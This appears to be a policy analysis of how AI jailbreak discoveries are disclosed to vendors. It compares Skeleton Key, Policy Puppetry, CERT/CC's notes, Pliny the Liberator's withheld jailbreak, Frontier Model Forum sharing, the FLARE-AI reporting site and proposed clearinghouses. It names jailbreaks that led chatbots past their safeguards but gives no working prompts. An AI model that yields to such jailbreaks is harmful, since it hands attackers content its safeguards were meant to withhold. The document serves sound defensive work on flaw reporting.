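In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, about attacks that carried over from one company's model to another's. Before publishing, they told the companies whose commercial chatbots they had tested. They also warned readers that some of the printed examples would probably stop working, which suggests that they expected the companies to block particular prompts, a much smaller job than removing the weakness. They gave no dates for these disclosures and reported no replies. Several of them worked at Carnegie Mellon, the university that houses CERT/CC, but they contacted the companies directly.

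Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* describes a jailbreak that Microsoft found and tried on models from six other companies: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Microsoft wrote that it had shared the research with the affected vendors before publication to help them decide what to change. Security Boulevard's *Skeleton Key the Latest Jailbreak Threat to AI Models* (2024) repeated the disclosure claim, but Microsoft appears to be the only source for it.

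It is not known how much notice Microsoft gave its rivals. It tested the jailbreak in April and May 2024 and published in June, so none can have had more than about three months, and some may have had a few days. Microsoft had mentioned the jailbreak, under the name Master Key, in a talk at its Build conference in May, but it did not say whether its rivals knew by then.

In other respects Microsoft told readers more than CERT/CC did a year later. It named the model it tested from each company, such as Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and gave the months of the tests. It also reported that the jailbreak partly failed on GPT-4, which resisted it in the form an ordinary user could try.

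Microsoft described its own fixes in some detail. It had added a filter for the AI models it manages on Azure, its cloud service, and updated the software behind its Copilot assistants. Azure customers can rent other companies' models, so the filter may have protected people who used a rival's model there, but it would not have protected people who used the same model on the rival's own website. Microsoft did not report what the six other companies changed, if anything.

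Microsoft also added Skeleton Key to PyRIT, its tool for testing AI systems, which gave other companies a way to check their own products. CERT/CC offered nothing comparable in April 2025. However, attackers can use the tool too, and Microsoft still published no results from a second round of tests on its rivals' models.

Microsoft is better placed than most finders to run a disclosure like this. It competes with most of these companies, but it also sells access to some of their models and builds its own products on OpenAI's, so its security staff presumably knew whom to contact.

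### Policy Puppetry, published a day before CERT/CC's note

On 24 April 2025 HiddenLayer, a company that sells security software for AI systems, published a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry. CERT/CC published its own note the next day. HiddenLayer listed models from eight providers, and SecurityWeek reported that the technique worked on all of them, with minor adjustments in some cases. CERT/CC's note lists seven of the same providers, but has Grok in place of Qwen, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba.

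Most of the large chatbot companies were therefore affected by jailbreaks from two unrelated sources that became public within two days. CERT/CC had warned most of them about its two jailbreaks weeks earlier, but it is unclear whether any of them knew of HiddenLayer's in advance. Neither HiddenLayer's announcement nor its longer technical post mentions notifying vendors. TechSpective's *One Prompt Can Bypass Every Major LLM's Safeguards* (2025) quotes four people from HiddenLayer and nobody from a company whose model failed. The Hacker News also described Policy Puppetry without a vendor's comment.

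HiddenLayer may still have warned the vendors, since security companies don't always mention doing so. Under its disclosure policy, HiddenLayer considers a vendor unresponsive after 15 days of silence and publishes details after 45 days, the same default period as CERT/CC's. If HiddenLayer followed this policy for Policy Puppetry, it would have written to the vendors by about 10 March.

HiddenLayer can't have given 45 days' notice for every model on its list. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April, ten days before HiddenLayer published, and Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April. Both companies may have had an earlier warning that the technique worked on their older models, which would have been more useful because they could have tested the new ones before release. Whether or not they had that warning, the jailbreak worked on both new models.

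Advance notice mattered more in this case than in CERT/CC's, because HiddenLayer published example prompts in its technical post and CERT/CC published none. Anyone could copy the examples the day they appeared. A vendor with even a week's warning could at least have blocked those exact prompts.

The difficulty of fixing the underlying problem is a poor reason to give vendors no warning, since they could have used a week, or 45 days, to filter the prompts before HiddenLayer published them. HiddenLayer might answer that the extra time would have made little difference to the problem itself. Jason Martin, its director of adversarial research, told TechSpective that the weakness lies deep in the models' training data and is "not as easy to fix as a simple code flaw".

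HiddenLayer also had a commercial interest in publicizing the finding. It recommended that companies add outside monitoring to their AI systems, and it sells such monitoring, whereas CERT/CC sells no protection against jailbreaks. The finding may be sound, but a business that profits when customers distrust vendors' safeguards has less reason to wait for the vendors to fix them.

Conor McCauley, a lead researcher on the project, said the team first found that the technique worked against ChatGPT and then discovered, "to our surprise", that the same prompt worked on practically all other models. Other finders could easily set out to report a flaw to one company and learn during testing that they have seven more to contact, each with its own rules. A coordinator can take over at that point, as CERT/CC apparently did when it added Meta and X to the April case after the first notices.

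HiddenLayer called the technique "Prompt Puppetry" in its short announcement, but the press calls it "Policy Puppetry". A CVE ID would have avoided the confusion.

### Pliny the Liberator's withheld jailbreak

On 24 July 2026, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher known for breaking the safeguards of new models soon after their release, announced a jailbreak said to work on all major models. Pliny withheld it and invited experts to make contact.

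That summer, anyone who found a jailbreak for every leading model had a new reason for caution, because publishing it might take the models away from their users as well as help attackers. In June, the US government had Claude Fable 5 withdrawn over a jailbreak whose seriousness people in the security field disputed. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows AI closely, relayed an account from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She said Anthropic had shown her the White House's report on the jailbreak and asked for her assessment. By her account, the report described IT experts asking the model to help find and fix bugs, which is ordinary defensive work. Willison feared that officials were ready to ban any model that could help people secure their code.

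No vendor is publicly known to have confirmed receiving Pliny's jailbreak or to have fixed it, and no outside expert is known to have vouched for it.

A test published five days after the announcement casts some doubt on the claim about "all" models. FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, estimated what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack FAR.AI tried, and that it found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could be jailbroken for a small fraction of that.

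FAR.AI's results don't refute Pliny's claim. FAR.AI measured only the attacks it ran, and nothing suggests that Pliny's was among them. A talented specialist may also find a jailbreak that testing on a fixed budget misses. And a jailbreak could "work" on Fable 5 by getting it to write something mildly forbidden, yet fail on the weapons questions that FAR.AI used. Pliny's claim is too vague to check unless it specifies the models, requests and success rates.

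Pliny withheld the prompt, which kept it from people who would have copied it, but the open invitation to experts meant that each company had to notice the announcement and get in touch. If Pliny had also sent the jailbreak to CERT/CC, the vendors would have received the details directly, and the public could eventually have read a note that gave dates but omitted the prompt. Nothing public shows whether Pliny tried this.

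### The channel between companies

A company that learns of a jailbreak can also share it privately with its competitors. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that large AI developers set up in July 2023, runs a system for this. It announced the system on 28 March 2025 in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, after all its members had signed the agreement. CERT/CC's April case had begun three weeks before the announcement and was published four weeks after it.

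The agreement covers flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and dangerous new capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum includes jailbreaks among its examples of flaws. In February 2026 its *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged "jailbreak repositories", presumably collections of prompts that a company can run against its own models. These could be more useful to an engineer than CERT/CC's note, which describes each jailbreak in a few sentences. Members had also shared improved safety protocols, and the Forum had used the exchange to develop guidance and test data on biological and cyber risks.

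The Forum keeps these exchanges confidential. It says its arrangements protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law, which bars competitors from colluding. Without such arrangements, lawyers at rival companies might forbid their engineers to share this information. Outsiders can't see which jailbreaks the members shared, who received them or whether anyone fixed anything. The only evidence that sharing helped members improve their security is the Forum's own statement, which gives no figures or examples.

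In June 2026 Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told a US congressional subcommittee that the Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Five of them make chatbots that CERT/CC listed in April 2025. The makers of the other three listed chatbots, DeepSeek, Mistral AI and X (with xAI, Grok's developer), are not members. Neither are Alibaba and Cohere, whose models failed in HiddenLayer's and Microsoft's tests.

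The gap matters most for Grok. X had only 17 days' notice from CERT/CC, and xAI was not a member of the Forum, so it could not have learned of the jailbreaks earlier that way. In FAR.AI's tests fifteen months later, Grok was one of the two models that took little effort to jailbreak. The other was Gemini, and Google is a member, so access to shared jailbreaks evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards.

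CERT/CC's note has no vendor entry for Microsoft, but the Forum gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a lawful way to warn it about Copilot. It is not known whether they did. They may not have been free to, because participants in a CERT/CC case agree to keep the flaw private until publication. A member that learned of the April jailbreaks from CERT/CC would probably have needed to ask CERT/CC's coordinators before telling Microsoft, which would at least have drawn their attention to Microsoft's absence.

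The Forum's channel could also reduce the effect of bounty NDAs that may stop a finder from warning a second company. OpenAI's public terms do not prevent it from passing a biology jailbreak to Anthropic through the Forum. But sharing is voluntary, so the finder cannot be sure it will happen, and DeepSeek and Mistral AI would still not be told.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum planned a trial of sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers, and wanted more channels to governments. It has not named any companies that joined the trial. In May the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) described sharing with government as voluntary and possibly informal, and called for clearer frameworks and legal protections to encourage it. An informal briefing may reach officials quickly, but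 it leaves even less of a record than the exchange between companies.

### The five disclosures compared

| Disclosure | Companies told in advance | Notice before publication | Replies on record from other companies | Fixes on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, July 2023 | Those hosting the commercial models tested | No dates given | None in the paper | None confirmed in the paper |
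| Skeleton Key (Microsoft), June 2024 | The affected vendors, according to Microsoft | No dates given; about three months at most | None in Microsoft's post | Microsoft's own products |
| Policy Puppetry (HiddenLayer), April 2025 | Not known | Not known | None known | None known |
| CERT/CC's note, April 2025 | Seven named companies | 17 to 50 days | One, from DeepSeek | Changes by "various" unnamed vendors |
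| Pliny the Liberator, July 2026 | Not known | Jailbreak not published | None known | None known |

CERT/CC's clearest advantage is that it put every notification date on one public page. Readers can see that X got a third as much notice as OpenAI. Cohere may have been treated just as unevenly in the Skeleton Key case, but nobody outside the companies could tell. Readers can also use the list to spot CERT/CC's own mistakes, such as the omission of Microsoft.

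CERT/CC also reached companies that Kuszmar, who found the jailbreak, could not. Kuszmar had failed to get through to OpenAI alone in 2024, but in March and April 2025 CERT/CC sent notices to seven companies, including one in China and one in France. This service is very useful to a lone researcher, much less useful to Microsoft, and probably somewhere in between for HiddenLayer.

The case that CERT/CC got more answers is weaker, since only DeepSeek gave a statement for the note. Comparing this with the zero replies in Microsoft's Skeleton Key post is unfair, because the post had no place for its rivals to reply. All six may have written back to Microsoft within a day, and some of the companies in CERT/CC's case may also have replied privately.

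The record on fixes is weak in all five cases, and a recent complaint makes CERT/CC's record look weaker. On 5 December 2026 the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published *Anthropic*, an article about a researcher who says Anthropic marked his jailbreaks "resolved" when they were not. The researcher is almost certainly Kuszmar, since the site links to his *IEEE Spectrum* essay and one of the jailbreaks is Inception. In July, he and collaborators from CERT/CC's parent institute had described seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. A few days before Anthropic's stock market listing, he tried Inception again and found that the same prompts still worked. He also says Anthropic has not answered his emails.

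This is one finder's account, and the site credits the article to a "newsbot", so it needs confirmation. If it is accurate, Anthropic did respond to the report at some point, even though its entry in CERT/CC's note has no statement. That would fit the theory that some vendors handled the case privately. It would also mean that CERT/CC's sentence about altered services was wrong about Claude, or that it was right in April 2025 and a later model lacked the protection. Anthropic has replaced its models several times since then, and a filter or training that worked on one model may not have carried over to the next.

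CERT/CC's note reports no test after the fix, so it can't show which of these happened. The disclosures that researchers ran themselves also lack such tests. Zou and colleagues, Microsoft and HiddenLayer also used different techniques on different generations of models, so even a complete set of repair dates would be weak evidence of whether a coordinator makes vendors act faster. A fairer test, which nobody is known to have run, would follow several jailbreaks of similar difficulty, some sent through CERT/CC and some sent directly to vendors, and retry each one on every affected service after a month and again after each new model.

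## FLARE-AI: one report sent to many vendors

In March 2025, while CERT/CC was notifying vendors about the April jailbreaks, 34 authors with ties to 24 organisations proposed a common system for reporting flaws in AI. Finders would describe each flaw on a standard form, and a new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass it to everyone who might need to act. Longpre and Appel, two of the authors, said these recipients included model builders, app developers, model-hosting services and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre would set and vendors could ask to extend.

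CERT/CC already did much of this for ordinary software, as the authors knew. One of them, Lauren McIlvenny, leads the AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) at the Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent. Their form would have improved on the April note because, for flaws in a model's answers, they recommended that finders report how often the relevant prompts produce the bad output. CERT/CC gave no such figure for either jailbreak.

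Some of the same people released FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), an open-source website, on 1 July 2026. They built the form but did not set up a new centre. Instead, FLARE-AI is meant to send reports to organisations that already handle them, including CERT/CC.

### Twelve reporting systems compared

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents before building the site (*FLARE-AI*, 2026). The table shows seven of them beside FLARE-AI. The US non-profit MITRE keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

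| Form | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports | Stated process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, on Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, for harmful content | 6–9 | 12–15 | No | No |
| Anthropic, on HackerOne | 5 | 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| Google, AI reward programme | 8–9 | 10–12 | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | No | Yes |
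| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | Yes | Yes |

The comparison and accompanying interviews revealed five problems. The first was that finders didn't know where to report flaws. Many AI researchers had never heard of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting routes, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC, so Kuszmar's trouble finding a contact in 2024 looks fairly typical.

Those who did find a form often couldn't tell whether it covered their flaw. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three in its reward programme. The organisations also sort flaws and harms into different categories, so a report written for one doesn't fit another.

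Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the exact model and version, and whether the finder used the company's website, its programming interface or another firm's product. Most forms collected only the model's name.

The fourth problem was that reports rarely reached other developers. Eight of the 12 systems had a stated process for sharing reports, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers passed them to competitors. A "Yes" in the table's last column is therefore weak evidence that anyone else would hear of a jailbreak.

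The last problem is that few of the systems gave finders any guidance on sexual images of children, which can be illegal to possess even as evidence.

The survey compared forms and policies, so it can't show which companies read their reports or act on them. Part of it is also out of date. The researchers looked at Anthropic's HackerOne form in July 2025, and Anthropic closed that disclosure programme in May 2026.

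Between June and August 2025, FLARE-AI's developers also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations. People who report flaws wanted a short form because a long one would discourage reporting, while the companies and coordinators receiving reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has up to 30 fields but requires only six answers, with questions that appear only when relevant. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which exposed gaps such as a missing "unknown" option. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

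Nine of the 49 experts worked for AI developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None worked for xAI or for DeepSeek, Microsoft, Mistral AI or X, the vendors of the other four services in CERT/CC's April note. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly consulted North American and European organisations, which may explain DeepSeek's absence but not Microsoft's or X's.

### A hypothetical jailbreak, from form to vendor

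Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes ChatGPT, Copilot and Mistral AI's chatbot write convincing phishing emails, and opens FLARE-AI to report it.

The researcher first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Answering yes to the last one ends the ordinary process and displays directions to the proper authorities. Here the answers are no, yes and no, so the submission should be a vulnerability report, not an incident report.

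Finders may disagree about how to answer the first question. Longpre and colleagues' sample report describes an experiment in which somebody extracted part of an OpenAI model's internal parameters. It is labelled a real-world incident, though a reader could just as well call it a test. Someone who got a chatbot to write malware but never ran it might be similarly unsure. The answer affects which questions come next and who receives the report.

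The researcher then lists the affected products and describes the flaw and its possible effects. They can also add the model versions, steps to reproduce the flaw and a success rate. The report has separate severity ratings for individuals and for society, which suits a transferable jailbreak because it may matter little on one service but more across many.

These fields might have filled some gaps in the April note, but a finder can answer "unknown" on FLARE-AI, and CERT/CC can still leave details out of what it publishes.

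FLARE-AI turns the answers into a JSON-LD file, a format that labels each piece of information and links it to related data. A program reading the file can identify Copilot as a product and Microsoft as its maker, without anyone retyping the report. The sample report covers only one company's models, so it doesn't show how well the format handles a flaw that affects several companies' models.

FLARE-AI then preselects developers, coordinators and incident databases as recipients, based on the products in the report, and the researcher can change the selection. Listing Copilot should put Microsoft among the recipients. This is the step that would have helped most in April 2025, when Microsoft had no vendor entry. It would also let every company on the list get the report on the same day. It wouldn't help a company whose product the finder tested later, and later testing may be why X got so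 little notice.

Sending the report straight to companies means they receive it before anyone has agreed when to publish. OpenAI might fix ChatGPT within a week and announce the fix while Mistral AI was still reading the report. The researcher can enter a disclosure plan, but it doesn't bind the recipients. In the sample report, the finder intends to publish within 30 days, sooner than CERT/CC's default of 45. CERT/CC's *Report a Vulnerability* advises finders to try the vendor first, which is sensible for a flaw in one product. For a jailbreak that works on three companies' chatbots, the researcher might do better to select only CERT/CC and let it set one date for everyone.

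A jailbreak is also riskier to circulate than many software flaws, because anyone who reads the prompt can use it at once. FLARE-AI is designed to send full technical details to developers and only public information to incident databases. By default the site doesn't store reports, which limits what could be stolen from it, but each extra recipient adds another place where the prompt could leak.

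If the researcher selects CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE through a link built by Greg Strom, an engineer at the Software Engineering Institute. Staff from CERT/CC and AISIRT review it and, "if warranted", arrange disclosure with the vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC doesn't accept every report, and it prioritizes flaws that affect several vendors and industries new to vulnerability disclosure. A transferable jailbreak meets both criteria.

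The minimum report may not contain enough information for this review. FLARE-AI requires six answers, compared with 13 on CERT/CC's own form, so the coordinators may need to ask the researcher for the rest. They can't do that if the researcher reported anonymously and left no contact details.

A thorough review could do more for users than the form. McIlvenny points out that people who find a problem usually spot it in one system and don't check whether other vendors, or companies that build on their models, have it too. She expects CERT/CC to examine flaws across platforms. In this example, its staff might try the jailbreak on Gemini and Claude, which the researcher never tested, and add Google and Anthropic to the case before anyone publishes.

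The vendors then get a notice through VINCE, as they did in March 2025, and FLARE-AI changes very little after that. A vendor can still ignore the notice. FLARE-AI lets companies send progress updates back to the finder, but they have to connect to the system and use it. FLARE-AI wouldn't have led any of the six companies that gave no statement in April 2025 to provide one.

FLARE-AI also standardises only the initial report, not the advisory that follows. DeepSeek could still deny being affected by a jailbreak that worked on its chatbot, and CERT/CC's CSAF file would still omit every vendor marked Unknown. FLARE-AI does not include a second test after a fix, so CERT/CC could again write, without giving evidence, that vendors had altered their services.

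McIlvenny says that CERT/CC can issue CVE IDs as well as vulnerability notes for flaws reported this way. This may not apply to jailbreaks, since neither of CERT/CC's 2025 notes on them has a CVE ID. Longpre and colleagues mention CVE-compatible fields for attacks such as prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, but don't name jailbreaks.

### "A few organizations" at launch

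Longpre and colleagues describe a system that can send a report to dozens of developers, agencies and databases. On its first day, however, the site delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to receive them, according to Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They didn't say how many there were or which AI companies, if any, were among them. For everyone else, the site listed suggested recipients and produced a file that the finder had to download and send.

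Even a finished report could save time, because the finder writes everything only once. Zhu and colleagues estimate that filling in forms to report a flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. But some companies may still insist on their own forms.

No later count of connected organisations appears to be public. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave described FLARE-AI as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to engage. A link to CERT/CC alone would still be useful, because CERT/CC can contact vendors that have no agreement with FLARE-AI, as it did with DeepSeek and Mistral AI.

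The site could also attract too many reports. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Knight (2026), in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*, that such schemes have to cope with large numbers of reports, many of them not serious, and need credible organisations behind them. CERT/CC's involvement helps with credibility but doesn't reduce the number of reports, which its staff would have to sort. Security researchers consulted on FLARE-AI also worried about near-identical reports with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that matches reports by meaning. Google gave the same problem of duplicates as a reason to keep jailbreaks out of its reward programme.

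Knight compares FLARE-AI to Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports of internet outages. The comparison is a little misleading, because Downdetector shows the public how many people have reported a problem, while FLARE-AI doesn't keep a central collection of reports. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how many jailbreaks have passed through it or what became of them.

In a notice on CERT/CC's reporting page, CISA said it would launch its own platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026 and would require all reports meant for CISA to go through it after 17 November. CERT/CC's VINCE would stay open, so FLARE-AI's link to CERT/CC shouldn't be affected. But a finder who wants CISA itself to act may also need to report the flaw through VINCE-NT, unless FLARE-AI's developers have connected it to the new platform.

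### CERT/CC's later notes on AI

CERT/CC is not known to have published a third note on chatbot jailbreaks, but the evidence is limited. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* lists 15 notes made public between 7 August and 16 September 2026, and none of their titles describes a jailbreak.

Three of the 15 concern AI software. One is about Seer, Sentry's AI debugging tool, which could run an attacker's input in a privileged environment. Another is about ExLlamaV3, a program for running language models locally, which an attacker could disrupt because it didn't check a number properly. The third is about Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for loading models, which saved code from the internet to the user's disk before checking that the user had agreed. The titles of the last two describe ordinary software bugs in products that people install. The Seer flaw might involve manipulating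 a model, but the harm is unauthorised code running on a computer, as with the PandasAI flaw in 2025.

These 15 notes cover about six weeks of the more than nineteen months since the April note, so CERT/CC could easily have published a jailbreak note at another time. Searching the list for "jailbreak" could also miss a relevant note, as it would miss the one on Time Bandit, which CERT/CC called a "security bypass vulnerability".

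The sample shows even less about FLARE-AI. If a finder had reported a jailbreak through the site on its first day, CERT/CC would have published the note in mid-August under its 45-day default. If the case had taken 100 days, as Okta's did, the note would have come out in October, after the last note in the sample.

iGuRu.gr reported that Software Engineering Institute staff worked with Kuszmar in 2026. If so, the institute still seems interested in jailbreaks. CERT/CC may be treating them more as a subject for research than for individual advisories, though it hasn't announced such a change.

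### A clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave see FLARE-AI as a first step towards an independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would accept reports all year from finders whose identity it had checked, and grade each report on a scale that AI companies had helped to write. Outside specialists would check whether dangerous-looking answers were in fact dangerous. The clearinghouse would then notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo, and help the companies share data for training their filters. Once the embargo ended, it would pay the finder from a fund supplied by the companies, help the finder publish, and release statistics on how common and severe jailbreaks were and how long each developer took to fix them.

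CERT/CC already handles notices and embargoes, but it doesn't offer payments or grades, or publish repair times for jailbreaks. Repair times would probably be the most useful addition. To calculate them accurately, someone would have to retest each chatbot after its vendor reported a fix.

Identity checks would fit poorly with FLARE-AI, which accepts anonymous reports. They make sense for prompts that extract advice on biological weapons, because the clearinghouse would discuss those prompts with the person who found them. For a jailbreak that produces phishing emails, they might only deter people like Pliny the Liberator, who work under a pseudonym.

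Money is a harder problem, because the AI companies would pay for the bounties and help write the scale by which the clearinghouse graded their products. That is still better than letting each company grade its own products, but a company unhappy with its grades could stop paying. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't name an organisation to run the clearinghouse, and nobody is publicly known to have funded one. The two hope the clearinghouse would give regulators a basis for compulsory repair deadlines, but until regulators set any, a company could ignore it as easily as it can ignore CERT/CC.

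### Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse

The US government also has an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse", but it does something different. President Donald Trump ordered its creation on 2 June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave the Treasury and other departments 30 days to set up a voluntary body that would coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", check those it found and help distribute patches. The White House (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, and companies that run critical infrastructure and makers of open-source software take part.

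"AI" in the clearinghouse's name refers mainly to the tool that finds the flaws, whereas a jailbreak is a flaw in the AI itself. Advanced models can now find weaknesses in ordinary software very quickly, and Gold Eagle is meant to sort these discoveries and get the software repaired. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on "AI discovered vulnerability and patching coordination".

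Neither the order nor the launch announcement mentions jailbreaks. Officials could stretch "software vulnerabilities" to include them, since CERT/CC has published jailbreaks as vulnerabilities. But distributing patches helps installed software, not hosted chatbots, so Gold Eagle probably doesn't cover a jailbreak like Inception. In late July the government still hadn't published guidance on how companies could take part, according to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) by the law firm K&L Gates.

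Gold Eagle could still affect jailbreak reports because it also adds reports to VINCE. K&L Gates describes a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and passes selected ones to VINCE, while GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* places the clearinghouse inside VINCE. Either way, CERT/CC's coordinators may face many more reports of ordinary software flaws just as FLARE-AI starts sending them jailbreaks. If they run short of time, they could easily put a flaw in hospital software ahead of a "low severity" jailbreak.

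However, Gold Eagle could also free the coordinators for harder cases. ExecutiveGov reported that, according to CISA, it helps VINCE take in reports, check them and remove duplicates. CISA's move to its own platform may also reduce the coordinators' workload.

A federal channel could offer legal protection that FLARE-AI can't. Under a 2015 law, companies that share cyber threat information with the government can get protection from lawsuits and public records requests. This might reassure an AI company that fears an admission could be used against it in court. But K&L Gates warns that the protection isn't automatic and that a report sent through a university-run platform such as VINCE might not qualify. When Gold Eagle opened, Congress had renewed the law only until 30 September 2026.

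Finders have weaker protection. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. Any administration can change that policy, and it doesn't stop a company from suing a finder for breaking its terms of use.

A bill that Deborah Ross, Jeff Hurd and Don Beyer introduced in the House of Representatives in June 2026 comes closer to what FLARE-AI's developers want, and some of the developers advised on it. Knight reports that it would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write standards for reporting AI flaws and keep a central database of them. Jailbreaks would fit under "AI flaws" far more easily than under Gold Eagle's "software vulnerabilities". FLARE-AI's lead developers expect the database to push companies to fix their systems by letting users compare those systems. Knight describes duties for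 NIST but doesn't mention a requirement for vendors to answer the reports.
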